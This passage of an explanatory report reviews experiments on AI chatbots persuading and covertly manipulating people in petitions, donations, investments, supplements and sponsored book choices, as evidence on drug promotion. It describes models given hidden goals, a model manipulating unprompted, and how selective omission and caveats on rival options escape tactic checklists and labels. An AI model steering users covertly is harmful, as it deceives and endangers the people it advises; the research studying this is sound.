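For the question of drug use, effects on behaviour matter more than effects on opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues built on two earlier experiments in which chatbots tried to persuade 14,779 people in Britain to take political action. Each persuasive conversation was about a real petition, on a subject such as child poverty, facial recognition or the protection of trees. The chatbot was instructed to get the participant to sign without revealing that aim. A window then opened in which participants could sign by entering their name and email address, which went to the petition's website. The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed by 19.7 percentage points compared with a control group that had chatted about a neutral topic such as recycling.

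The last of the 2026 experiments tested whether chatbots could also raise money. Hackenburg and colleagues worked with AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked to one of 18 canvassers from the firm, to an AI, or to a control chatbot. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to describe concretely what a donation would achieve. Participants could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

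Compared with the control chatbot, the canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per person and the AI raised 21.3 pence more. The AI therefore raised 14.7 pence more per person than the canvassers, with a plausible range of 11.3 to 18.1 pence. The share of people who gave something was 6 percentage points higher after talking to the AI, and those who gave donated larger amounts.

These were real actions, and the randomised design makes it very likely that the conversations caused them. But they were easy to take, because signing took a few seconds, participants could act as soon as the conversation ended, and the money they donated came from a bonus they had just received. Most people also approve of helping poor children. Someone considering a drug may have to find a dealer, spend their own money, risk their health and hide their drug use from their family. A later section covers experiments that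 offer harmful options, which come closer to that situation.

### How long the effects last

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o. Between 36% and 42% of the original change in opinion remained.

The 2026 experiments had a longer follow-up. In September 2026, the researchers contacted all participants, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too little to distinguish from zero.

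Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting months is hard to explain by participants giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. That is a reasonable defence of the opinion results, but it does not apply to the donations. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave. People may have been moved the first time and felt no need to give again, or some may have first given to please the researchers.

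One conversation about a charity evidently does not create a habit of giving, but a drug can create its own habit, as OxyContin did for many patients. The effect of a chatbot promoting a drug would need to last only until the person had tried it a few times. The chatbot could also bring up the subject every evening, whereas most participants discussed each policy once. Whether repeated conversations would maintain or increase the effect is still unknown.

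### Why opinions are a poor guide to actions

The petition experiments measured the chatbots' effects on both participants' opinions of each petition and their willingness to sign it, and found no evidence that the two effects were correlated. In a hypothetical example, one version of a chatbot raises approval of a petition by 12 points and signatures by 10, while another raises approval by 6 points and signatures by 20. A researcher who measured only opinions would wrongly conclude that the first version was better at getting people to sign.

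Opinions and actions also seemed to respond to different methods. Giving people information was again a good way to change their opinions, but it had no special advantage in getting them to sign. The researchers tried eight strategies to get people to act. Some chatbots asked people to plan when and where they would act, others led them from small commitments to larger ones, and others had them imagine regretting doing nothing. All eight produced more action than the approach that had worked best on opinions, and the differences among them were small.

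The missing correlation is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a correlation between effects on opinion and effects on behaviour is hard to detect when the strategies produce similar results. The comparison also doesn't show that beliefs are irrelevant, since someone who strongly opposes a petition is unlikely to sign it whatever the chatbot does. But it means researchers cannot assume that a change in opinion will produce a matching change in behaviour.

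If an experiment found that a chatbot raised agreement with the statement "this drug is safe" by 10 points, nobody could convert that figure into a number of new users. The number might be close to zero, because most people who come to think a drug is fairly safe still never look for it. It might also be larger than the change in opinion suggests, because a chatbot could encourage someone to take the drug without trying to change their beliefs about its safety. It could suggest an evening to try the drug, obtain a small promise and show an order button under its last message. A safety test that measured only opinions could miss such a chatbot.

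AI has done much worse than people at getting borrowers to repay overdue loans. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese lender that telephoned customers with late repayments. The lender randomly assigned some borrowers to AI callers for the first five days and others to human callers throughout. By the fifth day, the AI callers had collected less than the human callers, a difference equal to 12% of the overdue amount. Borrowers were less likely to promise an AI caller that they would pay, and less likely to keep the promise if they made one.

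The lender's AI dates from around 2021 and was far less capable than the chatbots in the 2026 experiments, so the size of the gap is out of date. Choi and colleagues suggest that people may feel less bound by a promise to a machine and less ashamed of behaving badly in front of one, which greater fluency would not necessarily change. Shame helps a debt collector, but it would usually hinder someone selling an illegal drug. A person too embarrassed to ask a friend about methamphetamine might ask a chatbot, so being a machine could help AI sell drugs, though no one has tested this.

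The opinion experiments may also overstate or understate what a chatbot could do in ordinary life. The participants were volunteers, and the researchers paid them about £12 an hour. Most stayed longer than the required two rounds of messages, so they were probably not just waiting for the end. Still, few people outside a study would choose to spend 14 minutes reading a stranger's case for a tax policy. A companion app can hold attention more easily, because its users come back voluntarily and may already trust it. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages within an existing relationship can be unusually effective, but all of their persuaders were strangers to the participants.

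## Experiments that pushed people toward worse choices about money and health

A chatbot with a hidden goal can change people's choices about money and, to a lesser extent, health, at least when the stakes are small. In the largest set of studies, people who talked to such a chatbot changed their investment plans far more often than people who read one-sided information cards, and more of them staked a small bonus on the plan. The chatbot changed fewer minds about a food supplement and had no detectable effect on whether people paid to try it. In a smaller study, participants shifted heavily toward bad options, but their choices were hypothetical. No researcher could ethically test whether a chatbot can persuade people to start taking a dangerous drug, so the evidence on that question will remain indirect.

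### Three kinds of decision

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine studies with 10,101 participants recruited through websites for paid online work. The UK, the US and India each had one study on public policy, one on investing and one on health. The chatbot, Gemini 3 Pro, had a covert goal in both of the conditions described earlier. The "tactics" version was also told to manipulate people, while the "goal-only" version was told not to deceive anyone or make things up.

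The control group's cards resembled things people read online. The policy cards gave arguments that supposedly came from top search results, and the investment cards gave the views of optimistic and pessimistic analysts. The health cards quoted three favourable reviews of the promoted supplement and three unfavourable reviews of the other, all supposedly from people who had tried the products.

| Subject | Belief | Commitment in principle | Commitment with money |
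|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Support for a proposal, such as live facial recognition by police | Sign a petition | Donate part of a bonus to a campaign group |
| Investing | How to divide an imaginary sum between a stable fund and a risky one | Ask to speak to a financial adviser | Stake a small extra bonus on the chosen division |
| Health | Which of two supplements to prefer | Ask to consult a health adviser | Give up part of a bonus for a few days' supply |

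The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious, but participants learned this only afterwards.

Akbulut and colleagues counted changes of belief in two ways, depending on where a participant started. For people who began neutral or on the promoted side, a belief counted as "strengthened" if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the promoted end of the scale. For example, on a scale where 0 means complete preference for supplement A, someone who leaned toward A with a score of 40 would have to reach 20 or lower. For people who began on the other side, a belief counted as "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint.

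The model argued for the stable fund in some conversations and the risky one in others, and the main results combine both. They therefore measure how well a model can steer people in general, which is only partial evidence of whether it can steer them into harm. Two of the behavioural measures are also odd proxies for harm, because asking for professional advice before investing or taking a supplement is usually sensible.

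### Larger effects on investments than on supplements

The table shows odds ratios for each AI version compared with the cards, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. An interval that includes 1 is compatible with no difference.

| Subject and outcome | Tactics version | Goal-only version |
|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) | 1.39 (1.12–1.73) |
| Policy: belief flipped | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) | 1.83 (1.43–2.35) |
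| Policy: signed petition | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) | 1.25 (1.06–1.48) |
| Policy: donated | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) | 1.25 (0.98–1.58) |
| Investing: belief strengthened | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) | 3.53 (2.71–4.61) |
| Investing: belief flipped | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) | 3.05 (2.33–3.98) |
| Investing: asked for adviser | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) | 1.16 (0.93–1.45) |
| Investing: staked bonus | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) | 1.38 (1.16–1.63) |
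| Health: belief strengthened | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) | 0.73 (0.58–0.93) |
| Health: belief flipped | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) | 0.79 (0.62–1.02) |
| Health: asked for adviser | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) | 1.05 (0.85–1.29) |
| Health: paid for trial | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) | 1.02 (0.77–1.36) |

The investment results look dramatic partly because they are given as odds ratios, which overstate differences in likelihood when outcomes are common, as they were here. Among people who had preferred the other fund, 65% switched after talking to the tactics version and 35% switched after reading the cards. The first group was about 1.9 times as likely to switch, but the odds ratio is 3.44.

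The cards also varied in strength. The investment cards strengthened the beliefs of only 17% of the people who could have shown that outcome, compared with 47% for the policy cards and 58% for the health cards. After a conversation with the tactics version, the shares were 49% for investing, 56% for policy and 59% for health. The AI strengthened a larger share of beliefs about health than about investing, but its advantage over the cards was greater for investing because the investment cards were so weak. Every group received some persuasion, so the AI's total effect is unknown for all three subjects.

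The clearest effect on behaviour was also in investing. About 62% of people staked their bonus after talking to the tactics version and 60% after the goal-only version, compared with 52% after reading the cards. As far as participants knew, this was a real decision, because they could lose half of the money they staked. But they staked it on the plan they had chosen, which might be mostly the stable fund, so the conversations may have made people more confident in their plans without making them more reckless.

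Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two. Indian participants were more likely to commit themselves in the policy and health studies, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. This fits the finding from the petition experiments that changes in opinion are a poor guide to changes in behaviour. The difference does not show that Indians are more susceptible to AI, because the comparison between countries included people who had only read cards.

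### The two supplements

The health task came closest to a decision about a drug. Participants chose whether they wanted help with sleep, digestion or inflammation, then compared two products. For inflammation, one was a new synthetic compound that supposedly reduced it by over 95% within two hours, but its side effects were uncertain because it had only recently gone on sale. The other was a plant remedy that reduced inflammation by 60% after repeated use and had no known adverse effects. For sleep, one tablet worked within 20 minutes but left 30% of users groggy the next morning, while the other was slower but gentler.

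The counts published by Akbulut and colleagues give these percentages:

| Outcome | Cards | Goal-only version | Tactics version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference strengthened | 57.7% | 50.0% | 58.7% |
| Preference flipped | 46.3% | 40.7% | 55.1% |
| Asked for a health adviser | 20.4% | 21.1% | 21.4% |
| Paid for a trial | 9.7% | 9.9% | 11.0% |

The tactics version flipped more preferences than the cards, but it was no better at strengthening them. The goal-only version was worse than the cards at strengthening preferences. Both differences from the cards only just reached statistical significance, so neither is very secure. The gap in flipped preferences between the tactics version (55.1%) and the goal-only version (40.7%) is much less likely to be due to chance. The manipulative tactics may explain it, but only the goal-only version was instructed not to deceive, which could explain some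 of the difference.

Participants gave the goal-only version of the health chatbot an average of 2.8 on a five-point scale for being knowledgeable, compared with 4.1 in the investment studies and 4.3 in the policy studies. They also found it more repetitive. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training on health topics may have made the model stick closely to the information in its instructions. It is also possible that the model had little to add because the supplements did not exist and it was not allowed to make things up. If chatbots persuade through the number of factual claims they make, as the political experiments suggest, having so little to add would have made this one much less persuasive. A chatbot promoting a real drug could draw on real research and leave out inconvenient findings.

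Six invented customer reviews would have worked about as well as the chatbot for a company selling a doubtful supplement. Those reviews may have been unusually convincing, because people value the experience of others who have tried a product.

The AI may have affected purchases even though the study found no significant effect. With the tactics version, the odds ratio for paying was between 0.87 and 1.53. Since 9.7% of card readers paid, the share among people who talked to the AI could plausibly be from about 8.5% to 14%. A true increase of one percentage point would be too small for a study of this size to detect, though it could matter across a large population. The measure was also rather blunt. It covered payment for whichever supplement the participant had chosen, so it seems to have counted people who rejected the model's advice and paid for the other product.

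### How often the model manipulated, and whether it helped

Akbulut and colleagues used another language model to search the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, disparaging other groups, casting doubt on other sources, casting doubt on the user's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies from the tactics version and 8.8% of replies from the goal-only version, so a model with a goal sometimes manipulates without being told to.

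More manipulation did not reliably bring more success. The tactics version manipulated more than three times as often in the policy studies, yet none of the four outcomes differed significantly between the two versions. Participants were less likely to move in the direction the model pushed when it appealed to fear or guilt, but more likely to when it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on other sources.

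These links may not be causal, because a model may use fear or guilt when someone is already resisting. Akbulut and colleagues also tested many combinations of tactics and outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the links may be due to chance.

The tactic counts are also approximate. The model that counted the tactics was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on difficult ones. Its agreement with experts on the difficult examples was 0.15, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Ordinary human raters scored lower, at −0.05.

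The list of tactics also leaves out selective omission, which the imagined companion app relied on. The app did not frighten, shame or hurry its user, or belittle his friends, so most or all of its messages would have counted as free of manipulation. A company that checked its chatbot against this list could miss the kind of influence that seems most likely to make a drug appealing.

### Imaginary purchases with worse options

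Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people choices with one good option and three that the researchers had designed to be harmful. In the DeepMind studies, by contrast, neither option was clearly wrong. Each participant considered either three situations about money (a fitness tracker, a weight-loss supplement and a clothes-shopping site) or three about personal troubles (poor self-image, a quarrel with a friend and a demanding boss). They rated the options, talked to a chatbot for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

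The chatbot was GPT-4o with one of three sets of instructions. A neutral version was instructed to find the option that best suited the participant. A manipulative version earned 100 points if the participant ended up preferring a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options and none for the best one. The third version had the same goal as the manipulative one, plus a list of 11 manipulative strategies from psychology research. All three received a summary of the participant's personality.

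| Change after the conversation | Neutral | Manipulative | Manipulative with strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money: shifted to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Money: shifted toward the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Personal: shifted to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Personal: shifted toward the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

These differences are large, and random assignment makes it very likely that the instructions caused them. The abstract gives slightly different figures for the money scenarios, 62.3% for the manipulative version and 35.8% for the neutral one, but the gap is still wide. Unlike in the comparison with cards, the neutral chatbot was actively helping people, so some of the gap comes from good advice that the other groups did not get, rather than from manipulation.

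Some of the choices counted as harmful were fairly mild mistakes. In the tracker scenario, the buyer had a $150 limit, and one harmful option was a $160 tracker with more features and a slightly better rating than the best option. The other harmful options were an unreviewed, pre-order-only product and a cheap product with a costly subscription. Even for the weight-loss supplement, the researchers designed the harmful options around financial harm rather than danger to health. They also counted a switch from one harmful option to another as a harmful shift, although the person may have ended up no worse off.

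Participants played the part of someone else, with a written request and a budget assigned to them. They spent no money and would never receive the product. A person who gives an unreviewed tracker the highest score might still hesitate to buy it. The DeepMind health studies illustrate this problem, since the tactics version flipped more than half of the preferences it opposed, but only 11% of people gave up any money.

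Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden goal alone is enough to shift people's choices, because adding a list of strategies made no difference to how many people shifted. But even the version without the list was told to "subtly steer" the user away from the best option while appearing neutral. This weakens the conclusion, because the chatbot had been given explicit instructions to manipulate as well as a hidden goal. The result does suggest that making a manipulative chatbot takes little expertise, since a few sentences of instruction were enough.

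The version with strategies mostly used pleasant ones. Its most common strategy was associating the harmful option with good feelings, which it did in 30% of replies about money and 46% of replies about personal troubles. Attempts to create urgency made up 3% or less. A chatbot steering someone toward a drug might therefore sound encouraging and kind, much like the companion app.

The study's results are of little use for predicting who is vulnerable. The researchers tested about 20 personal characteristics, and only one in each domain had a statistically clear link to the outcome. People with lower self-esteem made worse choices about money, and people with a stronger sense of social obligation made better ones about personal troubles. With that many tests, one or two links like these could easily arise by chance.

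### A small study of lasting effects

Most of these experiments ended on the day of the conversation. Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026) claim to show in *When LLMs Manipulate* that the effects of manipulation last for at least a week and spread from person to person. If true, this would supply two of the missing steps between a conversation and harm to a population, but the evidence is too weak to support the claim.

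The study had 120 participants from academic mailing lists and professional online communities, with an average age of about 29. A third had a background in computer science. Each participant completed 12 tasks in which an AI made a suggestion, sometimes neutrally and sometimes with an appeal to authority, urgency, popularity or the common good. The researchers combined compliance, trust and emotional reaction into a "behavioural vulnerability index" from 0 to 1. It averaged 0.58 for appeals to authority and 0.22 for neutral suggestions, with the other appeals in between.

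Asif and colleagues do not describe the tasks, name the AI model or give the weights for the three parts of the index. They do not report how many people followed the AI's suggestions, or whether following them would have been a mistake. The rise in the index could therefore reflect a large change in what people did, or mostly a change in how they felt.

Some of the paper's numbers also conflict. It reports an effect size (partial eta squared) of 0.41 for the difference between conditions, but the test result beside it implies about 0.19. It gives the correlation between the strength of manipulation and the vulnerability index as 0.71 in one place and 0.90 in another. These may be simple errors, or the two correlations may come from different calculations that the paper does not explain.

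The claim that the effect persisted relies on a separate index, measured a week later. The index was 0.61 for appeals to authority, but it was also 0.32 for neutral replies, which had no manipulative effect to persist, so it must partly measure something else. The evidence that the effect spreads comes from showing participants anonymous excerpts from other participants' accounts of their decisions. This is a reasonable first test, but the situation is very different from friends taking a drug together. The much larger and longer follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues is better evidence on how long an AI's influence lasts, though it concerned politics.

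### Warnings during the conversation

Most people who talked to Sabour and colleagues' manipulative chatbots described them as helpful, including 87% of those who discussed money with the plain manipulative version. Only 13% of that group mentioned any sign that the chatbot was influencing them, although the researchers had not asked about this directly. If people cannot spot manipulation themselves, software might be able to point it out.

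Two projects from 2026 test whether warnings help. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) builds on earlier research in which AI agents with hidden incentives changed people's beliefs during everyday advice conversations. It uses a similar manipulative chatbot, adds an interface that discloses the manipulation, and measures whether beliefs shift less.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) compares several kinds of alert in live conversations that contain manipulative design tricks. It records whether participants recognise a suspicious message and, separately, how often they choose the option the AI is steering them toward.

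Recognising a trick may not protect people from it. In Sabour's money scenarios, 29% of people who talked to the version with strategies mentioned signs of influence, about twice the share for the plain version. Yet the two groups shifted to harmful options equally often. Each group had only 38 people, so the difference in noticing may be due to chance, and some participants may have noticed only in hindsight. Still, the result fits the view, held by some philosophers, that manipulation can be overt.

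A warning can also do harm if it makes people distrust everything. Sabour's neutral chatbot moved almost a third of the money decisions toward the best option, and a user who ignored all advice would lose that benefit. A fair test of warnings would include honest chatbots and count the false alarms. It would also include manipulation by omission, which is hard to detect by checking one message at a time. To warn the user of the companion app, the software would need information that the drug causes dependence and would have to detect that six weeks of messages had never mentioned that risk.

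### Why nobody can run the decisive experiment

To answer the question, a randomised trial of a chatbot that promotes a drug would have to let some participants become dependent. Akbulut and colleagues rule out causing real harm to participants, citing the Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of principles for American research on human participants.

The same principles make even mild experiments less informative. Sabour and colleagues excluded people with physical or mental illnesses because the study might distress them. That was the right decision, but it removed some of the people a manipulative chatbot would be most likely to hurt. A trial of drug promotion would need to measure the effects on people who are depressed, lonely or recently off a drug, and an ethics committee would be least willing to include them.

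Researchers also have to correct the harmful influence after the experiment. Akbulut and colleagues showed participants an explanatory video and made them pass a quiz about it, and Sabour and colleagues explained which options had been best and why. Once participants learn that the chatbot was misleading them, researchers can no longer use them to study the persuasion's later effects, so experiments on harmful persuasion can measure a first choice but not whether it becomes a habit.

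A company could come closer to the forbidden experiment without calling it research, for example by showing two versions of a sales chatbot to random groups of customers and keeping whichever sold more of a stimulant. But it would probably record only purchases, and would have little reason to find out which customers became dependent or to publish the results.

### What other evidence can add

Simulated users let researchers study dangerous behaviour without endangering anyone. Experiments with them, such as the one that produced the methamphetamine advice, show what a system can learn to do, but not how often it would do so with real people. When Akbulut and colleagues repeated their policy conversations with simulated participants, the share of replies containing manipulative tactics rose from 30.3% to 64.5% for the tactics version, and from 8.8% to 22.3% for the goal-only version. The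 same model evidently behaves differently with real and simulated users. It is also an open question whether simulated users respond to persuasion as people would.

Natural experiments can measure real harm, because a company or government has already changed what people are exposed to. The comparison of states with and without triplicate prescription forms is the best example so far. If a companion app began to promote a stimulant in some states a year before others, researchers could similarly compare how stimulant use changed in the two groups.

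But the effect might be hard to detect. If 2% of a state's residents used the app and it led one in a hundred of them to start taking the drug, use in the whole state would rise by 0.02 percentage points. That is 200 people per million, which normal yearly variation could hide. To detect the effect, researchers would probably need the company's records of who had seen the messages.

Researchers can avoid the ethical problem of encouraging harm by testing whether AI can persuade people to give up a harmful behaviour. They could randomly assign smokers to a chatbot that encourages them to quit or to a leaflet with the same facts, then use breath or saliva tests six months later to check who still smoked. Unlike an opinion survey, this would test whether conversation can produce a lasting change in an addictive behaviour. The researchers could also vary the number of conversations to see whether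 the effect grows when the chatbot raises the subject every evening.

The result would not apply directly to starting a drug, because a first-time user has no craving to overcome and may enjoy the first dose. Tobacco advertising bans were clearly associated with fewer people starting to smoke but not with more people quitting, so the two behaviours may respond differently to persuasion. A chatbot that failed to help smokers quit might still be able to get teenagers to start. Volunteers in such a trial also usually want to quit, so a success would show that repeated conversation can affect an addiction, but not that it can overcome a person's better judgement.

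Randomly withholding promotion from some users, as suggested earlier for vaping ads, would also work for a chatbot that already promotes a product. Nobody would see more promotion than before. The main obstacle is that only the company can run such a trial, so it would have to agree to it or be ordered to by a regulator or a court.

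## Sponsored recommendations inside chatbots

A company can advertise in a chatbot by placing an ad next to the answers or by having the chatbot recommend the product. In a large experiment on choosing books, putting sponsored titles at the front of a chatbot's list had little effect. When the chatbot was instructed to promote them, 61% of people chose one, compared with 22% of people using a search page. But people were not clearly more willing to keep the book they had chosen, so the chatbot mainly changed which book they picked. By October 2026, ChatGPT carried ads in 89 countries. OpenAI says the ads do not affect ChatGPT's answers, and it refuses ads for recreational drugs, alcohol, tobacco and gambling.

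### Choosing an e-book

For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and asked each to choose a book to receive after the study. The catalogue held 5,495 popular recent titles with an average price of $7.40. Of the books each person saw, software randomly marked a fifth as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others. Someone unaffected by the promotion would have had about a 20% chance of picking one.

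The experiment had five conditions:

- Search placement: a search page showed ten results at a time, with two sponsored books at the top and no label.
- Chat placement: a chatbot searched the catalogue and displayed five books, the sponsored one first, with their ordinary catalogue descriptions.
- Persuasion: the chatbot wrote its own descriptions, under instructions to push the sponsored book strongly and never reveal that it was doing so.
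- Labelled persuasion: the chatbot pushed just as hard, but the researchers warned participants about the promotion and put a "Sponsored" label on the books.
- Subtle persuasion: the chatbot had to promote the sponsored book without arousing suspicion, for instance by keeping all its descriptions similar in length.

Each person in a chat condition talked to one of five leading models of the time: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Qwen3 235B or DeepSeek v3.2. After choosing a book, participants could keep it or swap it for $1. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again.

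| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Kept the book over $1 | Change in keeping after the reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 33.1% | −1.2 points |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 30.3% | −3.2 points |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 37.6% | −5.2 points |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 38.7% | −5.0 points |
| Subtle persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 38.2% | −5.2 points |

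Moving from a search page to a chatbot made no clear difference by itself, since the 4.4-point gap between the two placement conditions could easily be chance. Telling the chatbot to persuade added another 34.4 points, far too much to be chance. What the chatbot wrote about the books therefore mattered much more than their order.

The 61% is probably near the upper end of what a shop's chatbot would achieve with similar books. The model was instructed not to be afraid to be explicit and told that participants had consented to being deceived, which may have made it push the sponsored books harder. On the other hand, the sponsored books were chosen at random, whereas a real advertiser could promote the titles most likely to suit each reader.

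### How the chatbots promoted a book

Salvi and colleagues used three other language models to classify the tactics in each description and checked a sample against human judgements. In the persuasion condition, the chatbots used superlatives or emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for other books. They also linked sponsored books to the reader's stated tastes 65 points more often. Provably false claims were rare, and were 3 points more common for sponsored books.

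The chatbots also made unsponsored books look worse. They attached caveats to these books 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored ones, and gave them flat, minimal descriptions 42 points more often. These two tactics were the most strongly associated with people choosing the sponsored book. The association may not be causal, because the chatbots chose their tactics in response to each conversation. Gushing praise was so common that the researchers had little chance of detecting its effect.

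A chatbot could promote a sleeping tablet in the same way, without saying anything false, by describing the drawbacks of every other remedy and only briefly mentioning the tablet's own.

### Whether a label protects people

Few participants noticed the bias. In the persuasion condition, 22.3% reported any bias. In the subtle persuasion condition, 14.6% did, which is not clearly different from the 11.7% on the search page. People who did notice were usually right about which books the chatbot favoured. In the persuasion condition, 80% of the books they named were sponsored. Salvi and colleagues' main measure of detection accuracy counts everyone who noticed nothing as zero. By that measure, accuracy was 17.9% for persuasion, 9.5% for subtle persuasion and 35.1% with the label.

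Labels are the usual remedy for hidden advertising. Here, a label and a warning together reduced the share of participants choosing a sponsored book by only 5.7 percentage points, and more than half still chose one. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a 15-point fall to a 4-point rise, so a useful benefit is possible. The labelled and subtle versions ran in February 2026, two weeks after the other three, so comparing them with ordinary persuasion assumes that the two groups of participants were alike.

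Even with the label and the warning, only 39.9% of people said they had noticed bias. Some may have seen the label but not considered openly declared promotion to be bias. The chatbots also occasionally weakened the label by presenting sponsorship as a sign of quality.

A reader may know that a publisher paid for a recommendation and still like the look of the book, so choosing a labelled book is not necessarily a mistake. If manipulation has to be covert, the label removed much of it. But after the reveal, people who had seen the label changed their minds about as often as people who had not. This suggests that the label had not helped them understand how the chatbot was influencing them, although some may have changed their minds because they were annoyed to learn that the study was about manipulation.

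Most people stood by their choice after learning the truth. In the persuasion condition, 26 of the about 152 people who had kept their book switched to the dollar, roughly one in six. On the search page, 10 of about 133 switched. If the test is whether people endorse a choice once they know how it came about, the steering undermined a minority of choices.

A "Sponsored" label would help less when someone is buying a drug, because it would show that a seller had paid, but the buyer also needs to know about dependence and dangerous combinations. Salvi and colleagues suggest going beyond labels by separating recommendations from commercial goals, having outsiders audit a chatbot's instructions, or limiting the persuasive tactics the chatbot may use.

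### Redirecting demand and creating it

The offer of $1 tested how much people wanted their book. About two-thirds took the dollar, although the average book cost more than seven times as much. People were 4.6 percentage points more likely to keep their book when the chatbot tried to persuade them than when they used the search page, but the plausible range runs from 4.7 points less likely to 13.8 points more likely. The chatbot therefore did not clearly increase demand, though a modest increase is possible. Salvi and colleagues had predicted that people in the chat conditions would be keener to keep their book, but the data did not support this.

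They nevertheless see "genuine conviction" in the result, because people who had only given in to the chatbot should have been more likely to take the cash. The result could be explained equally well by people having no strong preference between the books. Someone who asks for a crime novel and sees five may like several of them about equally, and so may not mind being steered from one to another. The keep rate also covers everyone in each condition, including the 39% in the persuasion condition who chose an unsponsored book, so it does not isolate the people the chatbot persuaded.

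Sponsors can profit even if total demand does not change. Suppose participants kept sponsored and unsponsored books at the same rate. Of every 100 people using the search page, 33 would keep a book, and about 7 of those books would be sponsored. Of every 100 in the persuasion condition, 38 would keep a book, and about 23 of those books would be sponsored. The sponsors' share would roughly triple, while the total would rise by only five books, and even that rise is uncertain.

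The experiment could not have shown whether a chatbot can turn people into readers. The researchers excluded the roughly 65% of first-survey respondents who did not regularly read e-books, and every participant had to choose a book. A comparable study of alcohol would recruit regular drinkers and have each of them choose a drink.

A chatbot can harm people who are already choosing a drug, drink or supplement just by steering them to a riskier one. For example, 1,000 people might choose among five sleep remedies, one of which makes 5% of its users dependent, while each of the others makes 1% dependent. If 22.4% of people choose the riskier remedy, about 19 of the 1,000 become dependent. If a chatbot raises that share to 61.2%, about 34 do, even though the same 1,000 people are taking sleep remedies. A chatbot that promoted one of the safer remedies would lower the number.

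People would probably resist more when their health is at stake, so the book percentages may not apply there. Still, the DeepMind health study found a similar split, with more people switching their preferred supplement but no detectable rise in the number who paid for one.

The book experiment has almost no bearing on people who had not thought of using a drug. Evidence from tobacco is more relevant to them. Bans on cigarette advertising were associated with fewer new smokers, which would not be expected if the advertising only moved smokers between brands. Advertising can apparently recruit users, at least when it surrounds young people for years.

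A person who has a goal but no product in mind falls between these two cases. A student might ask a chatbot how to concentrate before an exam, when the options include more sleep, a timetable, coffee and a stimulant. If the chatbot dwells on the stimulant, gives each alternative one flat sentence, and the student then takes the stimulant, it has redirected a choice the student was already making and also created a new drug user. The imagined companion app did this to a user who wanted to do better at work and had not asked for a drug. Researchers could study the effect safely by letting people ask a chatbot about concentration, offering a harmless supplement among several free methods, and counting how many people buy the supplement.

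### Advertising in ChatGPT and Google's assistants

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads on adult users in the United States. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT*, the company promised to label the ads, place them at the end of relevant answers and not let them influence the answers. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had earlier warned that it was easy to imagine a dystopian future in which ChatGPT tells people what to buy. Reuters' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* reports that more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns by 21 October. Only the free plan and Go, a cheap subscription, carry ads.

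Google's chatbot app, Gemini, had no ads as of 30 April 2026, but a senior executive had said the company was open to them, according to Android Authority's *Gemini’s clean chat interface may not stay ad-free for long* (2026). Google already showed ads in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, and was testing them in AI Mode, its conversational search.

In September, OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, which its *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes as business-sponsored agents that people can talk to after clicking an ad. Resident's *OpenAI Is Turning ChatGPT Ads Into Conversations* (2026) says these chats are clearly labelled and separate from the user's original conversation. Advertisers can also adapt the wording of ordinary ads to the conversation in which they appear. The furniture retailer Wayfair confirmed it was taking part in the test, according to Digiday's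 *OpenAI’s next ChatGPT ad format*.

Digiday's *OpenAI’s new business agents give brands a free way into the conversation* reports that American online businesses can now publish, for free, a labelled agent that speaks for their brand. OpenAI builds the agent from the business's instructions and product list. The business sees only the general themes of conversations, so it cannot study individual customers' chats for weaknesses.

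### Products and people that OpenAI excludes

OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), in the version of 20 November, set these rules for products that bear on drug use and similar habits:

| Product | Rule |
|---|---|
| Illegal drugs | Never allowed |
| Cannabis, psychedelics and related equipment | Currently barred |
| Alcohol, cigarettes, vapes and nicotine products | Currently barred |
| Betting, casinos, lotteries and poker for cash | Currently barred, though a casino resort may advertise hotel stays |
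| Diet pills, detox programmes and supplements with unsupported health claims | Barred |
| Other dietary supplements | Possible if major retailers sell them widely and the ad makes no medical claim, or if OpenAI approves a US health advertiser |

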